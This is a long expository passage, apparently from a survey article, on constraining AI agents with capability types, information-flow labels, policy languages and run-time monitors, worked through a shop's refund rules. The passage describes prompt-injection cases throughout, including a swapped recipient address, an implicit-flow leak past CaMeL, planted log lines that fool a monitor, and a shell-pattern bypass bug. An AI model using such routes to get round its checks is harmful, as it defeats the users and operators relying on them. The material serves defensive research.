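The first line declares a new capability, and the second makes `refund` require it. The developer also writes a function that lends `RefundDesk` to a block of code, then rebuilds the library. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Each τ²-bench domain needed a few hundred more lines, which are about as long as the tool descriptions they replaced.

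The words `private[library]`, which are easy to overlook, prevent a script from creating its own `RefundDesk`. The earlier documentation left them out of its example of a new capability, so a developer who copied the example would have had to block forgery in some other way. The later version adds them and warns that every new capability needs them. Capability safety therefore depends partly on each library author, even in a language designed for it.

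New wrappers are also ordinary library code. `CheckedMailer` is one, and later versions of TACIT let an agent log in to an approved service with a key that it can't read. Developers can also narrow permissions through settings alone. The earlier documentation has no setting that limits which folders or hosts a script may request, but the later documentation describes a configuration file where the developer can list them. The library enforces the list at run time.

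Other limits come from the compiler. A capture set records which capabilities code may use, but not how often, in what order or with what amounts. Ordinary Scala types can express some of this, for example through a separate type for confirmed refunds. Zhao and colleagues plan to add refinement types to LACUNA's gaps, so that a gap could require a number below a given limit. The list of standard library functions that count as safe is also part of the compiler. LACUNA required a new compiler stage because Scala had no way to compile new code in the context of a running program.

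These features are still changing. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* announced safe mode as an experimental feature. Mazur's *Scala 3.9 LTS released!* lists only one newly stable language feature in the version meant for cautious users, and it is unrelated to capabilities. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable". A team that adopted it now would have to retest its interface with each new compiler version.

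### Which of the shop's rules this covers

Capture checking helps most with the rule that no customer's address reaches another customer, but TACIT's wrapper doesn't fit the shop as it stands. TACIT trusts the person at the terminal to see every secret. In the shop that person is a customer, so an agent could print a neighbour's address and the second channel would deliver it. The developer can fix this by giving the wrapper the same kind of session label that ties orders to a conversation:

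```
trait Private[S, T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Private[S, U]

show : (Session[S], Private[S, String]) ->{chat} Unit
```

A script can now show customers their own address but not anyone else's, because the label on another customer's address would not match. The Tainting Checker could not make this distinction with its two labels. The script can also send a parcel without reading the address, if the delivery function accepts wrapped addresses.

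Ordinary types already enforce the currency rule and the rule that refunds go only to the customer's own orders. Capture checking adds a time limit to the refund rule. If the login code grants the refund capability for one conversation, no script can save it in a function and use it in the next conversation.

A capture set can't count refunds, so the monthly limit needs a run-time check inside `refund`. Odersky and colleagues consider the library the natural place for such checks, though they leave the checks to future work. The types would still help by ensuring that a script can't avoid the count by paying out money another way. Capture checking does not help with the 14-day rule or the rule against fraud.

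## Can existing policy libraries constrain an agent, and what do they cost in finished work?

TACIT relies on a compiler feature that is still experimental. Haskell programmers, however, were writing libraries that restrict programs through types long before anyone built AI agents. Zhou and colleagues reuse such libraries in an approach they call language-based agent control. In their system, ELBA, an agent is an ordinary Haskell function (`::` means "has the type"):

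```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the types and functions the agent's program may use, `Prompt` describes the task, and `t` is the type the program must have. The developer chooses `t`, so any rule a library can express in a program's type also applies to the agent. ELBA accepts only Safe Haskell, a version of Haskell without the usual ways around the type system.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the language makes about the tool calls of well-typed programs still holds when those programs call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that gets a program from a model, checks its type and runs it. The result is another well-typed program, however bad the model is. This is a pen-and-paper proof, and it adds no guarantees that the language lacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, provide machine-checked proofs for their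 own small agent language and the interpreter that runs it.

### A bibliography without invented entries

In the first case study, an agent compiles reference lists that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer provides three functions, shown here in simplified form:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
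appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier. `Trusted` is an abstract type, so a program can get a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching one. The agent's program must have type `BibIO ()`, where `BibIO` is an effect type the developer defined for this task. Haskell's standard `writeFile` has the effect type `IO`, so the compiler rejects a program that makes up an entry and writes it to the file directly. The agent can still use ordinary code to sort the entries or pick the earliest one.

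Zhou and colleagues gave 100 topics to this agent and to a standard agent with a web search tool, both using Claude Sonnet 5. The standard agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA's agent made no such errors in 925. The types rule out invented entries, so the test mainly shows that the agent can still do its job under them. The types don't ensure that a paper is relevant to the topic, and any mistake in DBLP would end up in the list.

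### File access through path values

The second library limits an agent to one folder. Its functions accept a `Path`, a capability for a file or folder, and the agent starts with a single `Path` called `root`:

```
readRIO (root // "input.txt")      -- accepted
readRIO "/etc/passwd"              -- type error: text, not a Path
readRIO (root // "../secrets")     -- compiles, but fails when it runs
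```

The operator `//` makes a `Path` for something inside the folder. The third line type-checks because `//` accepts any text. When the line runs, `//` works out the real location, following any links in the file system, and stops the program if that location is outside `root`. As in TACIT, the types ensure only that every file access goes through this check.

Many coding agents check shell commands against a list of patterns. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug in Anthropic's Claude Code, which checked only the first part of a compound command against its list of forbidden commands.

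### Labels that change as a program reads

For information flow, ELBA uses the existing library LIO, which Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, describe in detail. LIO keeps a current label for each running computation, which records how secret and how trustworthy the data it has read is. Reading secret or untrusted data raises the label. Before any write, LIO checks that data with the current label may go to that destination. In the shop, a script could look like this:

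```
do address <- unlabel (addressOf neighbour)
   message customer "We have refunded your postage."
```

The script has the right type, but LIO stops it at the second line. The current label now includes the neighbour's secrets, and the customer is not allowed to receive them. The message contains nothing from the address, so this is a false alarm.

A program can avoid raising its current label too early by using `toLabeled`, which runs a computation separately and returns the result as a sealed value with its own label. The developer can also set a clearance, an upper limit on the current label, to prevent a program from reading certain data at all.

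As with files, the types determine which operations exist, and run-time checks determine which of them succeed. LIO's private constructor keeps untrusted code from mixing in ordinary `IO` operations, and the run-time checks use labels. Stefan and colleagues chose run-time labels because static analysis works poorly when new classes of users and new kinds of data appear while a system is running. In their example, a conference review system, the organisers can add reviewers at any time and, when they discover a conflict of interest, change labels to restrict who sees a review. The shop could likewise give each new customer a label without recompiling anything. The developer must decide at the start that all data carries labels and that every effect goes through LIO, but can decide later who may read what.

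The disadvantage, as with other run-time checks, is that a script can fail halfway. ELBA prompts the model again only after a type error, when no tool has run yet.

### Two models and CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a different defence against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in data. A privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, for example by having the surrounding software display `$email-summary-1`.

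An injected instruction therefore can't call a tool, but it can change a value. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the agent then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the wrong person. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same distinction between actions and data for agents that operate a computer. Altered data can also determine which branch of a plan the agent follows.

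Google DeepMind's system CaMeL adds a check on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example similar to this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Meeting tomorrow")
```

The privileged model writes this plan in a restricted form of Python before it has read anything. A special interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. The value of `address` comes from an email, so it counts as untrusted. The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, so CaMeL blocks the call or asks the user.

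*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's dynamic typing makes static analysis difficult, and a monitor that sees only one run can miss a leak. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL, shown here with the shop's data:

```
other = True
french = True
if neighbour.country == "France": other = False
if other: french = False
if french: message(customer, "Hello")
```

If the neighbour lives in France, the script skips the assignment in the fourth line. CaMeL tags a variable only when an assignment runs, so `french` still counts as public and the message goes out. A customer whose neighbour lives elsewhere gets no message, so receiving one reveals that the neighbour lives in France. LIO would stop the message because the script has read the country. This gap matters less if the planning model is honest, as CaMeL assumes, but TACIT assumes that the model may be working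 for the attacker.

ELBA can reproduce the two-model pattern by putting an agent call inside `toLabeled`. The inner agent reads the untrusted text and returns a sealed result. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, it can also make any tool calls its label permits. ELBA's main agent can also read data before it writes its next program.

### What the policies cost on Slack tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the Slack part of AgentDojo, which has 21 office tasks involving messages and web pages. They translated CaMeL's policies into LIO and ran both systems with and without them. This table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when nobody attacked it:

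| Model | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

The gap between the two systems is uncertain because there were only 21 tasks. With policies on, ELBA's lead was clearer under attack, where the team paired each task with five injected goals. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL in total, mainly because it calls the model again whenever the agent needs to react to data. Type errors caused only about 0.1 retries per run and accounted for 3.4% of the time.

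The standard attacks showed no benefit from the policies, because both systems resisted every injection even with the policies off. The team therefore ran a harsher test of ELBA, meant to approximate the worst case, with 735 runs for each model:

| Model | Injections resisted, no policies | Injections resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
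| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The models resisted between 425 and 621 of the 735 injections without policies, and all 735 with them. AgentDojo's scoring differed in 29 of the 2,940 runs because it counts opening a certain web address as a successful attack. The team reviewed these runs by hand and found no violation.

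The fall in completed tasks overstates the loss. Without policies, Opus 4.7 completed the user's task in 523 runs but resisted the injection in only 425, so in at least 98 runs it did what both the user and the attacker wanted. At most 425 runs were both complete and safe, compared with 351 when the policies were on. For Opus 4.8, the figures are at most 460 without policies and 312 with them, so a real loss remains.

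Other tests found similar losses. *SPA* (2026) describes another agent with flow control and reports that turning the control on lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo's 97 tasks from 52.6% to 27.8%. When Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with CaMeL and GPT-5.2, CaMeL's policies reduced successful runs from 32 to 18 out of 48.

### How much of the loss comes from the policy?

ELBA and CaMeL completed about the same number of tasks without policies, but under comparable policies ELBA completed roughly four more of the 21 tasks than CaMeL did. That difference comes from the mechanism, probably because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, a limitation that *Twin Agent* (2026) also describes.

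An older experiment more directly separates the effect of policies from the effect of hiding data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a Microsoft agent that hides untrusted data in variables and reveals it to the model only when necessary. On the Slack tasks with GPT-4o, a basic agent completed 93.3% without policies and 20.0% with them, while FIDES completed 63.8% without policies and 47.6% with them. Hiding the data lowered the completion rate when there were no policies, but more than doubled it when there were.

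Costa and colleagues also sorted the tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. "Send my last three emails to Anna" needs the same steps whatever the emails contain, while the steps for "If someone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar" depend on whether someone has asked. They classified 9 of the 21 Slack tasks (42.9%) as data-dependent. A policy that forbids untrusted text from influencing important actions blocks many such tasks by design. If CaMeL's policies block roughly these 9 tasks, 12 remain, and ELBA's 8 to 10 completed tasks are not far below that.

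The rest of the loss therefore comes mostly from the policy. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the Slack tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow, such as forwarding an untrusted channel's contents to a user mentioned in that channel. A company could recover some of these tasks by choosing a looser policy, such as one that trusts messages from its own staff, but it would then be exposed to anyone who took over a staff account.

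### Asking a person less often

A blocked action doesn't have to end a task, because the harness can ask the user to approve it. Zhou and colleagues see a strict policy as a filter that lets an agent do everything the policy can show to be safe and leaves the rest for a person to decide. But frequent approval requests are themselves a security problem. Willison warns that people who have to approve many actions may start approving everything.

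*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair to flow control. Earlier tests gave protected agents no human help, while unprotected agents acted as if someone had approved everything. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask before most actions that change something. The paper instead counts how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24.3%, while FIDES finished 50.1%.

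The same team's planner, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but tells the model what the policies are, so the model can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 interventions over the whole test, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7%. These figures assume that the person always recognises an attack. That assumption matters more with endorsement, because a user who endorses malicious data by mistake approves everything the agent does with it.

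Costa and colleagues describe a narrower exception, though they did not use it in their tests. The quarantined model may pass on only a yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a refund. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer but can't send instructions through it. *APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works at the company Archestra, also aims to let agents continue after they have read untrusted data. It reports that agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Its tests differ from AgentDojo's, so the figures are not comparable.

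Garby and colleagues let the model endorse data, but only in the plan it writes before it reads anything untrusted. Their agent, Randori, first practises the plan on made-up data, so that error messages from real data can't influence a second attempt. In the banking tests with the model Qwen3.7-plus, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. But about two thirds of the attacks needed tools that the plan never called, so they would probably have failed without any flow control. ELBA and TACIT let the model write code after it has read untrusted data, so they depend on their types and labels to stop attacks of this kind as well.

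Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking the endorsement stops the attack but also prevents the agent from paying an honest bill, because both would carry the same label showing that they came from an untrusted file. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this kind of attack either.

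## Can a rule be added after the interface is in use?

The shop's manager limits each customer to three refunds a month after the agent has already saved scripts that call `refund`. Checking each script in advance can't enforce the limit, so the software has to count each customer's refunds while the shop is running. The developer has to decide where to keep that count and how much existing code to change.

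### Changing the type of `refund`

The developer could require a permit for each refund:

```
permit : Session[S] ->{records} Option[Permit[S]]
refund : (Permit[S], OwnOrder[S], Money) ->{payments} Receipt
```

`permit` counts the customer's refunds this month plus any unused permits, and returns nothing once the total reaches three. `Permit` is affine, so a script can't use one twice.

The saved scripts no longer compile, but the compiler finds every one that needs changing, and an agent can usually repair them from the error messages. A repaired script can also collect all the permits it needs before it pays anything, so the limit won't stop it halfway.

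The count is still checked at run time. If the developer puts the check inside `refund` without changing the function's type, the old scripts still compile, but a script that pays two refunds may fail after the first.

### A different interface for each task

*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposes a system called Bastion, which would choose an interface each time an agent starts a task. Its policy is a function that takes an agent and a task and returns a module signature, which lists the commands the agent may use, and an implementation of those commands. The agent's program must type-check against the signature and can reach files or the network only through those commands.

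In the example, the signature contains the folders the agent may use. An access-control list sets the maximum, and a second AI reads the task and suggests folders to remove. The policy subtracts these from the list, so the second AI can only reduce the agent's access, even if its suggestions are wrong.

The shop could apply this idea to refunds. At the start of each conversation, the policy would look up the customer's refunds and, if there were already three, supply an interface without `refund`. A script to pay a fourth refund would then fail to compile. The manager could change the limit without changing any function's type, but a saved script might compile for one customer and not for another.

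The interface reflects the customer's refund count at the start of the conversation. If a customer with two refunds opens two conversations at once, each gets an interface that allows another refund. The shop therefore still needs a check at the moment of payment. Omar and colleagues described a plan for a prototype and reported no tests.

### Rules kept outside the code

A policy language keeps rules in a text separate from the program, and the system consults that text at every call. In Amazon's language Cedar, each rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that a request fails unless some rule permits it, and that one matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. A manager can therefore add a restriction without rewriting the existing rules. A solver can also compare the old and new sets of rules and look for a request that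 only one set allows.

The monthly limit might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.customer.refundsThisMonth >= 3 };
```

Cedar doesn't keep the count, so the application has to supply `refundsThisMonth` with each request. If the number is missing, evaluating the rule causes an error, and Cedar ignores rules that cause errors. The refund then goes through if another rule permits it. *Cedar* (2024) describes an optional type check that helps policy authors avoid such mistakes. The developer could also make sure that only one rule permits refunds and that it requires a count below three. A missing number would then block the refund.

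Amazon's AgentCore service checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only for $500 or less. The printed rule tests `amount < 500`, so it wrongly blocks a refund of exactly $500.

The monthly limit is harder to express there because the only context a Cedar policy can read is the tool's input, which comes from the agent, according to AWS's *policy schema constraints*. The developer could keep the count in custom code that runs before or after each call, a feature described in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). AgentCore has since added another policy language, Dogwood, which covers more than limits on tool inputs, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in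 Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

### A monitor with a memory

The most direct solution is a run-time monitor inside `refund`:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    with lock(order.customer):
        month = this_month()
        if log.count(order.customer, month) >= 3:
            raise Refused("three refunds this month")
        log.add(order.customer, month)
        return pay(order, amount)
```

The monitor keeps its state in `log`, which holds a customer and a month for each refund. The log has to survive restarts, and scripts must not be able to edit it. The lock prevents two scripts from both reading a count of two and then both paying. The monitor records each refund before paying it, so a crash between the two steps uses up one of the customer's allowed refunds but doesn't let an extra one through.

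When the log starts, it should already contain the refunds made earlier that month. Otherwise, a customer who has already had three refunds can get three more. The shop can fill in the log from its payment records if those records identify the customer.

The limit is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor that can only block actions is enough to enforce it. The developer doesn't have to write a new monitor for each rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used MonPoly, an existing program that checks a log against rules written in temporal logic. One of their rules forbids a third adjustment of a device within six hours, and the shop's limit has much the same form. They tested these timed rules only on logs they had written themselves. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that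 applies rules about order and state while the model is generating a tool call, so that the call obeys them.

### Proving part of a rule and checking the rest

Gradual verification accepts an incomplete specification, proves what it can before the program runs, and inserts run-time checks for the rest. *Gradual C0* (2022) illustrates this with a function that adds an item to the end of a linked list and must not create a loop. If the programmer writes only a few annotations, the tool checks the list as the program runs, which takes longer for longer lists. Adding annotations can let the tool prove more before the program runs and leave out some of those checks.

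The shop's developer could attach this condition to `refund`:

```
requires refundsThisMonth(order.customer) < 3
```

A new script that tests the count first might need no inserted check, as long as no other script can refund the same customer between the test and the payment. An old script without the test would get a check at the call, so nobody would have to rewrite old scripts on the day the rule takes effect. LACUNA also does some checking at run time, but there the compiler checks newly written code.

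The tool that inserts the checks becomes part of the trusted base. *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (Zimmerman, DiVincenzo and Aldrich, 2023) proves that a method of this kind is sound, and reports a soundness bug found in an existing tool in the process.

### Rules about things the interface does not show

The monitor works because `refund` receives an order and the order identifies a customer. Suppose the developer had written this function instead:

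```
refund : (PaymentRef, Money) ->{payments} Receipt
```

The monitor would receive only a payment reference and an amount. If it couldn't look up whose payment it was, it could limit refunds per payment or per day, but not per customer. The developer would have to change the function to add the manager's rule. A later rule can use only the events and values that cross the interface, and anything the monitor can look up from them.

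Kekatos and colleagues measured how much this matters by replaying recorded runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks. They started with rules that used only the type of action and then added other information:

| Information available to the rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also the user's approvals | Not testable | Not testable |
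| Also times and changes of state | Not testable | Not testable |

With the recipient available, a rule could flag only payments to people who did not appear in the earlier account data. This nearly halved the false alarms, although there were only 25 harmless runs. The logs contained no approvals and no times, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test rules that depended on them, such as a monthly limit.

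An approval field in the logs would not have helped, because the user sends only one message in each AgentDojo run and never gets a chance to approve anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, where agents talk with customers, the user gave permission before the agent made a change.

The recorded history also has to be reliable. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They stopped this by changing the rule so that the monitor treats a recipient as known only if the name came from the answer to a lookup the agent had made. Both versions of the rule gave identical results on logs without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

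A raw shell command hides almost everything. If the interface offers `run(command: String)`, a script can write a refund request to a file and then run:

```
curl -d @request.json https://payments.example/refunds
```

The monitor receives a piece of text with no customer or amount in it. In their work on *Sapien*, a Google system that checks agents' tool calls, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast `send_money(recipient, amount)` with `run_python(source)`. A rule can easily restrict the arguments of `send_money`, but restricting `run_python` would require analysing whatever program the agent passes to it. In tests on longer tasks, they switched off the Python tool and required each policy to restrict which terminal commands the agent could run.

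The developer could instead monitor the command through the operating system, which handles every file the command opens and every connection it makes. But the operating system doesn't identify which actions are refunds, and encryption may hide what the command sends.

Some effects involve no tool call. One attack in AgentDojo only asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its final answer. This attack accounts for 36% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out on that benchmark, because Sapien checks only tool calls.

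### What a later rule cannot undo

Adding a rule doesn't take back an address the agent has already sent or reverse a fourth refund it has already issued. The shop would have to get that money back from the customer.

Copies made inside the shop before the rule was added are also a problem. Suppose the agent has been pasting addresses into order notes, and the developer then seals the address field in a wrapper. The addresses in the notes are still ordinary text, so somebody has to search the notes or treat them all as secret. Similarly, if an earlier interface gave scripts the payment company's access key, a stricter `refund` doesn't affect copies of the key, and the shop has to ask the company to cancel it. There would be no copies if the interface had never given scripts the key.

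### Policies written by a model

A fixed policy is often too strict or too loose for an agent that does many kinds of work. The agent should be able to send money when the user asks it to pay a bill, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Several systems therefore have a language model write a policy for each task and use ordinary code to enforce it.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) introduced Conseca, in which a model writes the agent's policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and data that the developer trusts. The model doesn't see the contents of emails and files, where an attacker could hide instructions. In a small test, an agent completed 12 of 20 tasks on average with these policies and 14 without any. In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the policy allows only replies with "urgent" in the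 subject line, so it would block a legitimate reply headed "Server down".

Conseca checks each action separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that this can't prevent an agent from flooding someone's inbox with individually harmless emails. For the same reason, separate checks can't enforce a monthly limit on refunds.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks one call at a time, but lets the model revise the policy as the agent gets more information. A solver compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing extra, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it counts as an expansion and needs approval. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. Only 6% of the updates were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policies and the expansions, no attacks succeeded.

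*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller open model and got weaker results. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not name the account. The request alone did not contain enough information for a policy to exclude the attacker's account.

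Sapien, a successor to Conseca, can use information that the agent finds later. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", its policy could look like this in simplified notation:

```
list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient in past,
                                    amount in past)
```

The dot means "and then", and `@past` saves the result of the first call. The agent has to read the transactions first, and can then send money only to a recipient and in an amount found in those transactions.

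Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy left any way to reach the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer and the attacks use tools the task needs, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, twice as many as the list. Most of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, such as putting false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write.

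The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by between one and five of AgentDojo's 97. The flow-control systems had much larger losses, but they also restrict where untrusted data may go. Some tasks failed because of wrong guesses about data the policy writer had not seen. For example, one policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task.

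### How often the written rules are wrong

NOMOS has a model translate a company's written policy into rules once, in advance. Simple checks against the tools' declared inputs found structural defects in 37% of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 13% of 53 for a retailer. Eight of the airline rules tested an argument that the tool didn't take. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in.

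These checks can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required staff to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. With the rules that passed the checks, violations of the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing calls, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's.

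*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found similar mistakes. A model that wrote rules in a single attempt got wrong 62.5% of the policies that should deny access. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, so a rule meant for "the assigned nurse", for example, could apply to any nurse. By contrast, the model-written policies in *ActGov* (2026) were too strict on unfamiliar tasks, letting no attacks through but blocking much of the legitimate work.

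### Who vouches for the policy?

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy as a Python function, together with formal constraints, and a verifier tries to prove that the function meets them. At run time, another model reads the agent's output and fills in the function's arguments. If that model misreads the output, the policy check can give the wrong result even if the function is correct.

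VeriGuard stopped every attack in its main test, but so did a simpler defence that asked a model whether each action broke the policy. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. Those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the simpler defence. No attacks were succeeding even before the team added the proof step, so the test doesn't show that the proofs prevented any. A model wrote the constraints, and Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to confirm that the constraints express what the user meant.

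Solvers also cannot determine whether the manager wanted three refunds or four. Progent's solver can show that one policy allows no more than another. AWS uses automated reasoning to find drafted policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions that can never be met. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that its policy-writing model is safe, and warns that a hijacked agent could work out the likely policy and reach its goal through permitted steps.

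Somebody who knows the intended rule therefore has to approve it. The user is often the obvious choice, but in the shop the user is the customer. Progent and Sapien both treat the user's request as the source of authority, so a customer who asks for five refunds could get a policy that allows five. The same customer would also approve any expansion of that policy. The manager has to set the monthly limit instead, in a layer that no task's policy can loosen. Progent has such a layer, but its rules can check only the current call, so the shop's own code still has to count the refunds.

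The monitor is short enough that the manager and developer can read it line by line together. They can also replay last year's refunds through it and look at the customers it would have refused. The shop might have refunded one of them for a single faulty order in four parts, and the manager would have to decide whether that counts as one refund or four.

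## How much code can AI now prove correct, and what do the proofs leave out?

Replaying last year's refunds tests the monitor only on cases that have already come up, while a proof can cover every possible case. Few companies could afford proofs in the past, because specialists had to write them by hand and large projects took years. AI models can now write very long proofs in days, and a small program can check them. But a proof establishes one statement about one description of the code, and people have found bugs in verified software by checking what the statement or description left out.

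### From a program to a logical condition

Suppose the shop sets aside a budget for goodwill payments. A function goes through a list of claims and approves each one that still fits:

```
def approve(claims, budget):
    paid, left = 0, budget
    for claim in claims:
        if claim <= left:
            paid, left = paid + claim, left - claim
    return paid
```

Its specification has a precondition, `budget >= 0`, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, `paid <= budget`, which must be true when it returns.

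The list can have any length, so a tool can't check the loop by following every possible number of rounds. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and remains true after each one. The obvious candidate is `paid <= budget`, but it is too weak. It allows a state in which `budget`, `paid` and `left` are all 10, and a claim of 5 would then raise `paid` to 15. The program never reaches that state, but the checker can't tell this from the invariant. A stronger invariant excludes it:

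```
paid + left == budget  and  left >= 0
```

From the program and these annotations, a verification tool derives conditions that no longer contain a loop:

```
start:  budget >= 0
        implies  0 + budget == budget  and  budget >= 0

round:  paid + left == budget  and  left >= 0  and  claim <= left
        implies  (paid + claim) + (left - claim) == budget
                 and  left - claim >= 0

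end:    paid + left == budget  and  left >= 0
        implies  paid <= budget
```

If a claim doesn't fit, neither variable changes, so the invariant stays true. Once all three conditions hold, the function meets its specification for every list of claims and every budget of zero or more.

Like refinement type checkers, languages such as Dafny, and Verus for Rust programs, pass these conditions to an SMT solver, which can show that no counterexample exists. The programmer often still has to supply the invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) calls this a barrier to adoption, because most developers have never studied the logic involved.

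In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the proof's author writes out the argument or calls a procedure that constructs it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

### The author proves and the recipient checks

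Finding the invariant for `approve` takes some insight, but checking the three conditions takes only algebra. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, uses this difference. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only its own memory. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it complies. The recipient's software derives the necessary logical condition from the program, checks that the proof establishes it, and only then runs the program.

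The author can't substitute a proof about another program, because the recipient derives the condition to be proved from the code it received. If someone alters the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Peter Lee tried the idea on small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system. Because the system had checked the proof in advance, it didn't have to check each memory access while the filter ran.

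This arrangement suits AI models because the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. As Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Proof-carrying code also makes it easier to add a rule late. The shop could change its policy without changing the language or the type of `refund`. Every script, including saved ones, would then need a proof for the new policy, but saved scripts that already obeyed the new rule could often keep their code. The policy would still be limited to what the checker can express, such as which functions a script calls and with what arguments.

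### How fast the cost has fallen

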